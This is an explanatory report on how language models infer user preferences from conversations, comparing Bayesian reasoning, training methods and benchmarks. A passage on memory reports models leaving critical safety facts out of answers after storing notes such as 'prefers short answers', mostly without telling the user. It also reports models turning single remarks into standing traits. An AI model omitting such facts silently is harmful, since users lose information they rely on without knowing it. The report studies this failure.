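# How language models infer user preferences from conversation, and whether reasoning helps

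## Preferences, question topics and reactions

Preference inference means working out a person's unstated preferences from what they say and do. Websites have long done this using clicks, purchases and likes, while chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use conversations. A conversation contains at least two kinds of evidence about what the user likes: the subjects they ask about and how they react to the answers. These can suggest different preferences, and a model that relies on the wrong one will misjudge the user.

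The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". The comparison matters because someone can like jazz but like nearly everything else more. For an assistant, a preference also has to last. A user who wants a short answer because their train is about to leave may not prefer short answers in general. So "preference" here means a user's lasting disposition to like some content, style or option more than another, and an interest is a preference for a subject.

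Interests are hard to infer because what a person asks about may depend a lot on their circumstances that day. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that adapt to their users, separates behavioral preferences, such as a liking for a certain tone or style of reasoning, from topical ones, which include interests and likes or dislikes of particular things. According to the survey, behavioral preferences are often stable across tasks, while topical ones vary more with context.

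Preferences also differ in whether they rule out alternatives. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a positive preference, where the user enjoys something and has nothing against the alternatives, from an exclusive one, where the user accepts only that thing. An assistant that mistakes a positive preference for an exclusive one will recommend only jazz to a user who likes jazz but is open to other music.

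### Jazz and woodworking

Suppose a student with a music assignment asks an assistant three questions about jazz history: how bebop grew out of swing, what modal jazz is, and why so many musicians left New Orleans for Chicago. The student answers each reply with "ok, next". That evening the same student asks one question about woodworking, how to cut a dovetail joint by hand, then replies with delight and asks two follow-up questions, one about saws and one about which wood to practice on.

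A reader of topics counts three requests about jazz against one about woodworking and concludes that the student likes jazz. A reader of reactions sees three shrugs and a burst of enthusiasm and concludes woodworking. (A follow-up is itself a question with a topic, so a careless count could come out at three all. It belongs here to the reaction to the answer before it.)

The conclusion about woodworking is better supported. The assignment explains the jazz questions whether or not the student likes jazz, whereas the delight about woodworking is hard to explain unless the student likes it at least somewhat. This isn't proof, though, because a student who loves jazz may also type "ok, next" when a deadline is two hours away. How strongly the evidence favors woodworking depends on how probable each message would be from a student who likes the subject and from one who doesn't.

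The question topic is the subject of a user's request, whatever the reason for asking. Topics are an imperfect guide to preferences because people ask for different reasons. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about real users. One user had typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and the saved note read "User likes Nirvana." That guess is probably right more often than not, but someone making a playlist for a friend could have typed the same request. GPT-4o, which the study used to grade each note against the conversation, rated this one as weakly supported.

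Gifts are a clearer example of the same problem. *HabitusMem* (2026), which concerns a memory system for AI agents, includes ten test cases where an item is a birthday gift for the user's sister. The gift alone is weak evidence of the user's own taste. But the user in these histories has already stated an interest of their own (in one, jasmine tea), so an accurate memory can include both facts. All ten memories recorded the gift correctly. When two language models checked these memories, one accepted only one of the ten and the other accepted nine. It is evidently hard to judge whose interest a topic reflects, even when the reason is written down.

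A reaction is what the user's next message shows about what they thought of the last answer. Thanks, a correction, a follow-up and a change of subject all count. Reactions are more direct evidence of what a user likes than topics are, but users often write very little that reveals them. The best evidence on this comes from *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which had 1,058 people chat with one of 20 models about tasks of their own choosing. As they chatted, they recorded why they sent a message and what they thought of a reply, producing 10,174 notes that the assistants never saw.

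A language model then rated how much of each private note the user's message conveyed, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage). Reasons for sending a message averaged 3.22, and reactions to the previous reply averaged 2.00 (minimal overlap). Three of the strongest models available at the time also tried to guess the notes from the conversation. Their guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, even though the models could see the user's next message, if there was one, when guessing reactions.

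Users leave much of their dissatisfaction out of their messages. Jin and colleagues found 1,000 instances of it in participants' private notes and 450 in the messages from the same conversations. Participants also mostly went on to extend the conversation, whatever they privately thought of the reply. In the woodworking example, the two follow-ups alone are therefore modest evidence of enthusiasm, and the student's open delight is stronger evidence. The participants were paid volunteers working in ten-minute windows, and writing down their thoughts may have changed them, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary use. Still, the gap between what users think and what they type seems too wide to be an artifact of the study conditions.

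(Jin and colleagues use "reaction" for the private thought. In what follows it means only the part that shows in the next message, since that is all an assistant can see.)

### Explicit and implicit evidence

Evidence is explicit when the user states the preference, as in "I avoid spicy food", and implicit when someone has to infer it. Guo and colleagues divide this range into four levels. At the first, the user states the preference directly. At the second, the user mentions it while talking about something else. At the third, the user hints at it through rhetorical questions, metaphor or emotion. At the fourth, the user never states it in any one conversation, and it emerges only from experiences reported across several. The models they tested did worse as the preferences became more implicit. Guo and colleagues also point out that many real conversations are only about a task and reveal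 nothing personal, which is easy to forget when designing a system to infer preferences.

Question topics are nearly always implicit evidence. Reactions can be explicit about one thing and implicit about another. "This is brilliant" explicitly praises an answer, but it is only implicit evidence that the student likes woodworking, because the student may have enjoyed the clarity of the explanation rather than the subject.

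Gena (2026), in *Mind Modeling*, points out that the same behavior can come from several states of mind. Her example is a care robot that notices an elderly person hesitating and not mentioning a medication. The person may believe they have already taken it, may have forgotten, or may be avoiding the subject. Gena proposes that a system keep all of these as hypotheses, each with a degree of confidence, and revise them as evidence comes in, rather than record a trait such as "low adherence", as a conventional profile would. The paper is a conceptual proposal with no experiment, but its advice fits a reply like "ok, next" well, since boredom, haste and quiet satisfaction could all produce it.

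### Inferring, following and eliciting

Writing on personalization often runs together three abilities that can come apart.

Inferring a preference means working it out from the existing conversation, for example that the student likes woodworking. Following a preference means respecting it in answers once the model has it, for example by using woodworking to explain fractions when the student later asks for help with them. Eliciting a preference means asking about it, for example "Is the jazz for a class, or would you like more of it?"

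Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, tested how well models elicit preferences by asking questions. In one example, a simulated user (a language model playing a person with a hidden profile) wanted restaurant tips for Mumbai and avoided spicy food, but would say so only when asked. GPT-4o-mini started with broad questions and asked about dietary restrictions on its third. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with the regional cooking of Maharashtra and reached spice on its fifth. Across all tasks, success ranged from 32% to 98% depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden facts. The test mostly measures how well a model chooses questions, because an answer like "I avoid eating spicy foods entirely" leaves little to infer.

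Guo and colleagues test whether models follow user preferences. They place a preference somewhere in a long history and check whether a later answer respects it. When the history states the preference outright, this tests following directly. When the preference is only implied, the model has to infer it first, so a bad answer could mean that the model failed to infer the preference or that it inferred it but didn't follow it.

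This report is about how models infer preferences, and it covers question topics and reactions only where they relate to preferences. Preference inference is the hardest of the three to observe from outside, because a model can be wrong about a user for a long time before any answer reveals the error. Asking the user would often settle the matter, but few users would tolerate an assistant that checked every guess, and some systems draw their conclusions after the conversation, when there is nobody to ask.

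### Models that answer at once and models that reason first

A model that works through a conversation before replying might weigh the evidence better than one that replies straight away. An instruct model is a language model that has learned to follow instructions and starts its answer immediately. A reasoning model writes a long stretch of intermediate text before its answer. There it may restate the problem, try an approach, find a mistake and go back. This text is usually called extended reasoning or thinking, and the written record of it is called the reasoning trace.

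Reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, is typically how models learn to reason before they answer, according to *HyperThink* (2026). This helps on complex tasks but takes more time, since the reasoning trace is usually much longer than the answer. An instruct model can also lay out steps, but it does so inside the answer rather than in a separate phase beforehand.

Many current models can answer with or without reasoning. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) explains that the software controls this through the template it wraps around the user's question. To turn reasoning off, the software uses a template that already contains an empty reasoning section, so the model goes on to the answer. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same.

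If one model is run on the same conversation with reasoning on and with reasoning off, any consistent difference comes from the reasoning. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) lists Qwen3 32B and the Claude 4.5 models as models that can switch between the two. OLMo 3.1 comes as two separate models, Think and Instruct, so comparing them mixes the effect of reasoning with every other difference in their training.

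Not all of the newest models let developers turn thinking off. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, developers can turn it off in Claude Sonnet 5 and, except at the highest effort settings, in Claude Opus 5. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and the model determines when and how much to think.

### Why a wrong conclusion lasts

Assistants now keep information about users between chats, so mistaking a student's jazz assignment for a love of jazz can affect later conversations as well as the current one. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes a background process that draws on many past conversations to build up ChatGPT's information about a user, without the user having to ask. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude adds to its memory during the chat, and the feature is on by default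 for individual users. Both companies let users see and correct what the assistant has stored.

Dash and colleagues collected 2,050 notes from ChatGPT's older system of saved memories, and only 4% followed a message with a recognizable request to remember or forget something. The GPT-4o grader classified 77% of the notes as direct statements or paraphrases of what the user had written, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. Poorly supported notes such as "likes Nirvana" are therefore not typical, but at that rate a user with a hundred notes would have about nine of them, and the researchers saw signs that earlier notes influence later ones.

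*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) examines how one line stored in memory can affect later answers. Cahyono gave five models 100 everyday decisions in which a good answer had to include certain critical facts, such as a safety warning, and varied only what the assistant remembered about the user. With the line "Prefers short, simple answers" in memory, every model left out critical facts more often. The share of answers missing at least one critical fact rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Most answers that left out critical facts gave the user no indication that anything was missing.

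That line represented something the user had said. Cahyono also let the models write their own notes after a chat about an unrelated chore, such as organizing a garage, in which the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Depending on the model, the notes included the remark in 78% to 100% of cases, often as a general trait. GPT-6 Luna wrote that the user "gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult". Four of the five models then omitted critical facts from later answers on other subjects 5 to 14 percentage points more often than when their memory had no such note.

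Some of that rise came from having had any earlier chat. Compared with the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 8 points. The harm from a self-written note is therefore less certain than the harm from a stated preference. But the models turned one remark into a standing description of the person in nearly every run.

In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, participants noticed this happening to them. One said the AI treated them as "introverted" in every situation, though they were sometimes outgoing. Another had often confided in the AI, and objected when it took this to mean that they wanted a listener and not advice. The first participant said explicit corrections could help, but users can only correct mistakes they notice. A student who keeps getting examples from jazz may just assume that the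 assistant likes jazz examples.

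## How an ideal observer would infer a preference, and how far models fall short

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, can combine the student's three jazz questions and three "ok, next" replies into one estimate. An observer who applied it perfectly would learn as much about a user as the conversation allows, so researchers can measure language models against such an observer.

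### Bayes' rule for a conversation

Let θ (theta) stand for the user's hidden preference, such as "likes jazz" or "doesn't like jazz". The user asks questions q, the assistant gives answers a, and the user reacts to them with r. With t for the number of the turn, the rule is:

P(θ | q, a, r) ∝ P(θ) ∏ₜ P(qₜ | θ) P(rₜ | θ, qₜ, aₜ)

The left side is the probability of a preference given the whole conversation. The sign ∏ means the observer multiplies together the terms for every turn. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer calculates the right side for each possible preference, then scales the results to add up to 1.

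P(θ) is the prior, which is what the observer believes before this user types anything. If three in ten students like jazz, the prior for "likes jazz" is 0.3.

P(qₜ | θ) is the probability that someone with preference θ would ask question qₜ. A question about jazz is evidence that the user likes jazz only to the extent that people who like jazz ask such questions more often than people who don't.

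P(rₜ | θ, qₜ, aₜ) is the probability of the reaction, given the preference, the question and the answer. It depends on the answer because silence after a clear explanation suggests something different from silence after a muddled one. The formula has no separate factor for the answers because the assistant writes them from the visible conversation, without seeing θ. Given that conversation, an answer is equally probable whichever preference the user has.

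The formula simplifies heavily by assuming that each question depends only on the preference, not on earlier messages or the user's circumstances.

### The jazz example in numbers

When there are only two possibilities, odds make the arithmetic easier. A probability of 0.3 equals odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the student likes jazz than if the student doesn't.

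The numbers here are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a student who loves jazz is 1.5 times as likely as other students to ask each jazz question. The ratio is low because plenty of students ask about jazz for other reasons. Suppose also that jazz lovers reply flatly to a good answer 20% of the time and other students 60% of the time, a ratio of 1/3.

| Evidence counted | Odds that the student likes jazz | Probability |
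|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 | 30% |
| Three questions | 0.43 × 1.5³ = 1.45 | 59% |
| Three questions, three flat reactions to good answers | 1.45 × (1/3)³ = 0.05 | 5% |
| Three questions counted as one | 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64 | 39% |
| Three questions, three flat reactions to poor answers | 1.45 × (0.5/0.6)³ = 0.84 | 46% |

Topics alone give 59%, and the reactions bring the estimate down to 5%.

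Both figures depend on assumptions that may be wrong. The 59% comes from counting the three questions as independent evidence, but a single assignment produced all of them, so the second and third add almost nothing. Counting the three as one piece of evidence gives 39%, not far above the prior.

The 5% figure depends on the answers having been good. If they were poor, a jazz lover might reply flatly 50% of the time and another student 60% of the time. Each flat reply then has a ratio of 0.5/0.6, and three of them lower the probability from 59% to 46%.

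The three flat reactions could also share a cause, such as the student being in a hurry. Counting the questions once and the reactions to good answers once gives odds of 0.21, or about 18%. So the same six messages can support estimates from 5% to 46%, depending on why the student wrote them. In every case, though, the flat reactions lower the estimate that the topics alone would give.

There is less evidence about woodworking, but it is stronger. The calculation again starts with a probability of 0.3 and a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the single question. If open delight is four times as probable from a student who likes woodworking as from one who doesn't, the probability that this student likes it rises to 72%, before counting the follow-up questions.

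### Choosing flights for 624 simulated users

To measure how close a model comes to the ideal, researchers need a task where they can calculate the ideal exactly. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses flight recommendations. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which one the user wanted.

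The study simulates users with a simple formula rather than a language model. Each user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four features, where −1 for price means a strong preference for cheap flights. The user multiplies each flight's features by these weights, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total. There are 624 possible users, excluding the one whose weights are all 0. The assistant never sees the weights, so it has to infer them from the choices. A choice is closer to a reaction than to a question topic, since it shows what the user thinks of the options.

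For comparison, Qiu and colleagues wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that applies Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every set of weights that would have led to a different flight, then bases its next recommendation on the average of the remaining sets.

After each round, the researchers tested every assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, without feedback. Random guessing would score 33%.

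| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy rose 23 points between the first round and the last, while five of the eight models gained three points or fewer. Llama 3 70B, the best of the models, was as accurate after five rounds as the Bayesian Assistant was after one. An earlier version of the work, *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?*, found that the Gemma 2 models did not improve as evidence accumulated.

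The task is hard for people too. Qiu and colleagues had 720 participants act as the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. The participants improved by 8 points, more than any model except Llama 3 70B, but finished far below the Bayesian Assistant. When they had little evidence, they tended to rely on simple rules such as picking the cheapest flight. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary by two of the study's co-authors, reports that language models often rely on simple rules too.

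That rule works quite well for real travelers. When 500 people took the role of the user, the untrained models were accurate from the start, because most people want cheaper flights, but they didn't improve over the rounds. In terms of Bayes' rule, they had a sensible prior but made little use of the evidence. This fails users with unusual preferences. Among the simulated users, Gemma 2 9B did worse the further a user's preferences were from its prior for people in general.

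### Whether the models failed to infer or failed to use

Qiu and colleagues tried several ways to help Gemma 2 9B without training it. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs a model to reason step by step in its answer. The prompt told the model to estimate the user's preference for each feature and then use those estimates to choose a flight. Accuracy after five rounds was 39%, against 37% without the prompt. Extending the conversation to 30 rounds left it at 37%. (Gemma 2 9B is a small instruct model, so this result says little about models with extended reasoning. Qiu and colleagues left that question open.)

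Two other results suggest that inference was only part of the problem. When the researchers asked the model to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and calculated the best flight from those ratings, accuracy rose to 48%. So the model had picked up something about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect. When they gave it the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user, its recommendations were still only 38% accurate.

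*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) found a similar gap in seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, a model received 50 movie ratings from an unknown user, with the titles removed, and descriptions of four types of user. It had to judge which type this user was and predict the user's rating of another movie. The score measured how far the model's probabilities were from the Bayesian ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100.

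The distance for the type of user fell from 61 for the smallest Llama model to 45 for the largest, so the larger model inferred the type more accurately. But the distance for the predicted rating rose from 28 to 53. Some distance is unavoidable because the Bayesian calculation used each type's full range of ratings and the models saw only averages, but that doesn't explain why the larger model did worse at predicting ratings. One possible reason comes from a simpler task, predicting a biased coin, in which small models often changed their estimates too little as the flips came in and larger ones often became too confident.

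All these models are several generations old, and newer ones may keep learning for longer. *BASIS* (2026) tests whether a model can work out what a user believes but hasn't said. In its preference tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol's score for inferring those beliefs rose from 42% to 64% with five steps of interaction, and to 67% with ten. Unlike most models in the flight study, it learned from the interaction, but the scores don't measure how much more an ideal observer would have learned.

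### Training on educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues also trained three of the smaller models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 6,240 example conversations about flights. They compared two kinds of example. In oracle teaching, the assistant in the examples always recommends the flight the user wants. In Bayesian teaching, it recommends the flight the Bayesian Assistant would recommend, which is often wrong in the early rounds.

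Oracle teaching raised Gemma's accuracy after five rounds from 37% to 61%, Llama's from 38% to 62% and Qwen's from 37% to 53%. Bayesian teaching raised them to 76%, 75% and 68%, respectively. All three models now improved from round to round and did better than the human participants.

A model learns more from the Bayesian Assistant, which makes mistakes, than from an oracle that always gives the right answer, because the Assistant's guesses nearly always follow from what the model can see. Suppose a user first chose a cheap, slow flight over an expensive, fast one. The Bayesian Assistant will lean toward cheap flights in the next round, and a model can learn to do the same because the reason is visible in the conversation. The oracle might correctly recommend an expensive flight because this user cares strongly about leaving early, but nothing in the conversation so far points to that. A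 model that learns from the oracle must therefore fit many answers that it couldn't have worked out.

With enough examples, the unpredictable part of the oracle's answers should average out, and the two methods should give similar results. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they trained on more examples, so this may not be the whole explanation.

They did rule out the idea that mistakes help simply by making the training data more varied. When they trained Gemma on oracle examples in which the assistant recommended a random wrong flight 40% of the time, roughly the Bayesian Assistant's error rate, Gemma reached just 45% accuracy after five rounds. The Bayesian Assistant's starting assumptions weren't essential. Even when it started with a prior opposed to Gemma's expectations about users, training on its guesses brought Gemma to 66% accuracy.

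Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for the difference inside the trained Gemma models. The model with Bayesian teaching agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, and the one with oracle teaching 69%. The researchers then estimated what each model believed about the user from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and calculated the best flight from those beliefs. Using these flights instead of the models' own recommendations raised agreement by only 2 points for Bayesian teaching but by 9 points for oracle teaching, so the model with oracle teaching had information about the user that it wasn't using.

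They also altered the belief inside each model to see whether the recommendation would change when it should and otherwise stay the same. The model with Bayesian teaching got this right 77% of the time, and the model with oracle teaching 52%, close to chance. Bayesian teaching thus seems to improve both what a model infers about the user and how much its recommendations depend on that inference.

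The training also helped on tasks the models hadn't practiced. On hotel recommendations, which have the same structure but different features, Bayesian teaching on flights raised Gemma from 37% to 66%. On a shopping task with real products and written descriptions, it raised Gemma from 54% to 73%, while oracle teaching reached 61% and training directly on the shopping task reached 84%. The shopping result matters most for chat assistants, because nobody can list every preference a shopper might have and run the exact calculation. But the shopping task still has a few options, repeated rounds and a clear right answer each time, which most conversations lack.

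### Inverse planning with a language model

Another approach leaves the model as it is and has ordinary software apply Bayes' rule. It builds on inverse planning, which means working backward from what someone does to what they want, assuming they act sensibly given what they know. Researchers usually have to write out every possible goal and action by hand, which is impractical outside small puzzles. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) have a language model do this instead, a method they call LAIP.

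The language model first lists hypotheses about the person's preferences, with a prior probability for each. For each hypothesis in turn, it then estimates how likely the person would be to take each available action if that hypothesis were true. Once the person has acted, the software multiplies each prior by the estimated probability of that action under the hypothesis, and scales the results so they add up to 1. These become the priors for the next step.

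In the test, a simulated diner can choose between Chinese, Mexican and Japanese restaurants. The restaurants are usually open, but the diner has to get close to one to be sure. In one case the diner passes the Chinese restaurant, continues until it sees that the Japanese one is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food. The route suggests that the diner likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican, but an observer who looks only at the meal will conclude that it likes Chinese food best.

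With 20 hypotheses, LAIP running on GPT-4o gave this ranking a probability of 48%. The same model gave it 12% with chain-of-thought prompting and 1% when asked directly. ReAct and Reflexion, two prompting methods that have a model reason or reflect repeatedly, gave it 4% and 0.3%, and their confidence that the diner preferred Chinese food increased. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner turned back anyway, LAIP's probability for the ranking correctly fell to 0.3%.

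Gelpí and colleagues then compared seven language models with an exact Bayesian calculation on ten different routes. GPT-4o's probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the exact ones when it used LAIP (1 would be a perfect match), and 0.26 when it used generic chain-of-thought prompting. For the much smaller Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.55 with LAIP and 0.04 with chain-of-thought prompting.

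GPT-4o's correlation was 0.97 when it did the final calculation itself, so arithmetic wasn't what limited it. The correlation fell to 0.80 when a single prompt asked it to carry out all of LAIP's steps at once. The improvement seems to have come from asking the model, separately for each hypothesis, what such a person would do. A general instruction to think step by step doesn't make a model work through the hypotheses this way, which may be why it helped so little in both this study and the flight study.

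In another test of LAIP, a woman named Carol tries to work out what her coworker Alice likes to eat by watching her choose four meals. Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but she gets something she likes only once. The other three times, her circumstances limit her choice. For example, she has an upset stomach or is in a small town with nothing but fast food. LAIP gave a combined probability of 37% to the hypotheses that Alice loves Thai food and that she loves Indian food. The same model without LAIP gave them 5%, and gave 62% to comfort food, cheap meals and simple home cooking. LAIP gave less weight to the other three meals because almost anyone would have eaten them in those circumstances, just as almost any student with a jazz assignment would ask about jazz.

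LAIP takes a lot of compute, since it calls the language model at least once for every hypothesis at every step. It also can't infer the true preference from any amount of evidence if the model doesn't include that preference in its list of hypotheses. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the list may contain stereotypes.

LAIP's evidence here consists of actions, but the same reasoning can apply to what people say. *Where and What* (2026), a paper on recommending products in conversation, compares how likely a user's words would be if the user liked an item with how likely they would be if the user disliked it. This is the likelihood ratio from the jazz example, but the probabilities come from a language model instead of being made up.

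### What the ideal leaves out

Bayes' rule gives the best possible conclusion only if the observer uses the right probabilities. The Bayesian Assistant had an exact model of how its simulated users made their choices, but nobody has such a model for real people.

In Qiu and colleagues' study, the 500 human participants who acted as users rated their own preferences and then chose flights, with instructions to be consistent with the ratings. Their choices matched the ratings only 60% of the time. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that users always choose according to their preferences, so a single inconsistent choice makes it permanently rule out a person's stated preferences. The models trained with Bayesian teaching only approximate the Bayesian Assistant's reasoning, but they were more accurate than it was with these users. The trained Gemma model also did better than the Bayesian Assistant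 when simulated users chose the wrong flight between 10% and 60% of the time.

This shows that an exact calculation based on wrong assumptions about people can do worse than a rougher one. It doesn't count against Bayes' rule, since a version that allowed for occasional slips would do better.

Words are harder to model than choices because people express themselves differently. In a medical task by Samanta and colleagues, a patient who reports the worst pain ever may be in danger or may exaggerate everything. The strongest models eventually gave about 80% probability to the patient's true way of talking, but the models didn't reliably use this to judge how urgent the case was. Thanks and complaints to a chat assistant are hard to interpret for the same reason. "Amazing!" is strong evidence that a user liked an answer if they rarely say it, but almost no evidence if they say it after every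 answer. A good observer therefore has to learn how a user reacts in general while learning what the user likes, which requires data on real reactions.

The formula also gives θ a single value for the whole conversation, but people can change their minds. The student who was indifferent to jazz in March might come to like it after a great concert in April. *Where and What* adds a term for how the user's preferences shift from one turn to the next. Old evidence then counts for less, but the observer has to decide whether a surprising message reflects a real change in preference or a one-off exception.

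Users sometimes have no settled preference for a model to infer. The student who has asked about one dovetail joint may not yet know whether they like woodworking, and a good answer could decide it. The formula leaves this out, because in it an answer can affect how the user reacts but the user's preference is fixed. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that assistants should help people form preferences as well as elicit the ones they already have. In its shopping test, no model recovered more than 54% of what the user wanted, and a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions only asked users to confirm something they had already said clearly.

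## How preference inference is measured in dialogue

In the flight study, Qiu and colleagues knew every simulated user's preferences and could calculate the best possible guess after each round. Nobody can do that for an ordinary conversation, so researchers usually test preference inference in dialogue with invented users. They give each user a hidden preference, produce a conversation that reveals it, ask the model a question that depends on it, and score the reply. A flaw in any of these steps can make a model look better or worse at inference than it is.

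### Choosing the preference

A hidden preference is useful in a test only if a model can't guess it without the conversation. Nearly everyone likes a clean hotel room, so a model can assume that a user does without inferring anything from what the user says.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a test that pairs each preference with a request that a generic answer would probably get wrong. For example, someone who has said they don't like jazz asks what to do in New Orleans, where many of the usual recommendations involve jazz. PrefEval has 1,000 such pairs on 20 everyday topics. Each preference appears in one explicit and two implicit forms, which makes 3,000 items.

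Guo and colleagues built their test, RealPref, around invented people instead of separate preferences. Each of its 100 profiles has ten preferences, plus three that someone could reasonably infer from those ten, for a total of 1,300. In the instructions for generating the profiles, the researchers ruled out clichés such as disliking fast food and asked for some unconventional or mildly unhealthy tastes. Otherwise a model could score well by assuming every user wants what is good for them.

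*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) screened its questions by giving each one to five models without the conversation and keeping only those that all five got wrong. This removes questions that are easy to guess, but it leaves many where the natural guess is wrong, so a model that ignores the conversation can do worse than chance. This probably partly explains why ten of the 25 models tested scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing among five options.

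The answer key can also be true of the invented user without following from the conversation. In HorizonBench, preferences can change after a life event. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the change in preference, and the answer key still treats direct advice as correct.

Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and found that only 17.5% of the life events they studied caused large shifts in several related preferences. After a life event, an ideal observer might well keep assuming the old preference, which is often the better guess unless the event points to a particular change or the user later shows the new preference, as some do. When the researchers added one sentence stating the change, the accuracy of two of the newest models rose by 11 to 22 points. They conclude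 that models retain what users said but fail to update their inferences about those users. But accuracy could also have risen because some of the original conversations didn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

### Producing the conversation

In PrefEval's explicit form, the user states the preference in one sentence. In one implicit form, the assistant offers several options and the user accepts or rejects some of them. In the other implicit form, the user talks about something else for four to eight turns and reveals the preference in a single sentence. Zhao and colleagues then insert unrelated chats between this evidence and the final request, up to a total of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

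Guo and colleagues argue that these implicit forms are nearly explicit. In one, the user mentions a gluten-free snack and a severe intolerance, which comes close to stating the preference directly. In RealPref's most implicit form, a user might say in one conversation that they're willing to try the gym, in the next that they can't stick to it, and in a third that a dance class feels great.

Evidence can also be too faint for anyone to infer the preference. To check for this, Guo and colleagues gave human testers only the relevant conversation and four possible answers. The testers chose correctly 98% of the time when the user hinted at the preference and 96% when it emerged across several conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, did about as well. So these preferences are easy to infer once someone has picked out the right passage. When models do badly with the full history,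 the more likely cause is that they don't find or use the evidence.

Researchers can also generate the conversation during the test instead of writing it in advance. Tsaknakis and colleagues did this to test how well assistants elicit preferences. In each conversation, one language model plays the user, another is the assistant being tested, and a third is the judge. After every exchange, the assistant writes a complete answer to the user's original request, and the judge checks whether it satisfies all the hidden preferences. The conversation ends at the first success or, in the tasks about personal preferences, after ten exchanges. The researchers report how many exchanges the assistant needs and how often it succeeds, which ranged from 32% to 98%.

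With three hidden preferences, all the assistants succeeded about 90% of the time when the subject was medical care but only 20% to 50% of the time when it was shopping. Live conversation makes models harder to compare, because each one asks its own questions and so gets different evidence about the same user.

### Scoring the reply

Multiple choice takes the least work to score because it needs no judge, but models can often find the right option by comparing the options with one another. For a user who dislikes gym routines, for example, three of the options are structured workouts, so the fourth, a community dance, stands out. When Guo and colleagues removed the conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still chose correctly 56% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Asking a yes-or-no question about one option at a time mostly solved this. Without the conversation, the same model then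 scored 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

A more realistic method is to give the model an ordinary request and see whether its answer respects the preference. This requires a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. In PrefEval, the judge answers four yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it violates the preference, acknowledges the preference, makes up a preference, and is helpful.

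Together, the answers give some idea of what went wrong. If a reply recommends a jazz club without mentioning that the user dislikes jazz, the model probably failed to identify the preference. If the reply mentions the dislike and recommends the club anyway, the model identified the preference but didn't follow it.

Without such a breakdown, a bad score says little about inference. Zhao and colleagues found that after ten turns of unrelated conversation, most models respected the preference less than 10% of the time. On restaurant questions, where users had stated the preference outright, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 7% and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 50%. With one added sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences, these scores rose to 91% and 98%. Gemini evidently could find the preference, but it rarely used it without a prompt. (These models date from 2024,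 so the scores are more informative about the test than about current assistants.)

In PrefEval, multiple-choice and free-answer scores had a correlation of 0.73 across models, prompting methods and conversation lengths. Multiple choice can therefore roughly rank models, though it makes all of them look better than they are in ordinary use.

Judges make mistakes too. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of their judge's decisions by hand and found errors in 5%. Guo and colleagues' judge scored answers from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general quality. On 100 answers, its scores correlated at 0.88 with a human's. Tsaknakis and colleagues checked their judge against the majority vote of three other language models, which is weaker evidence because language models may make the same mistakes.

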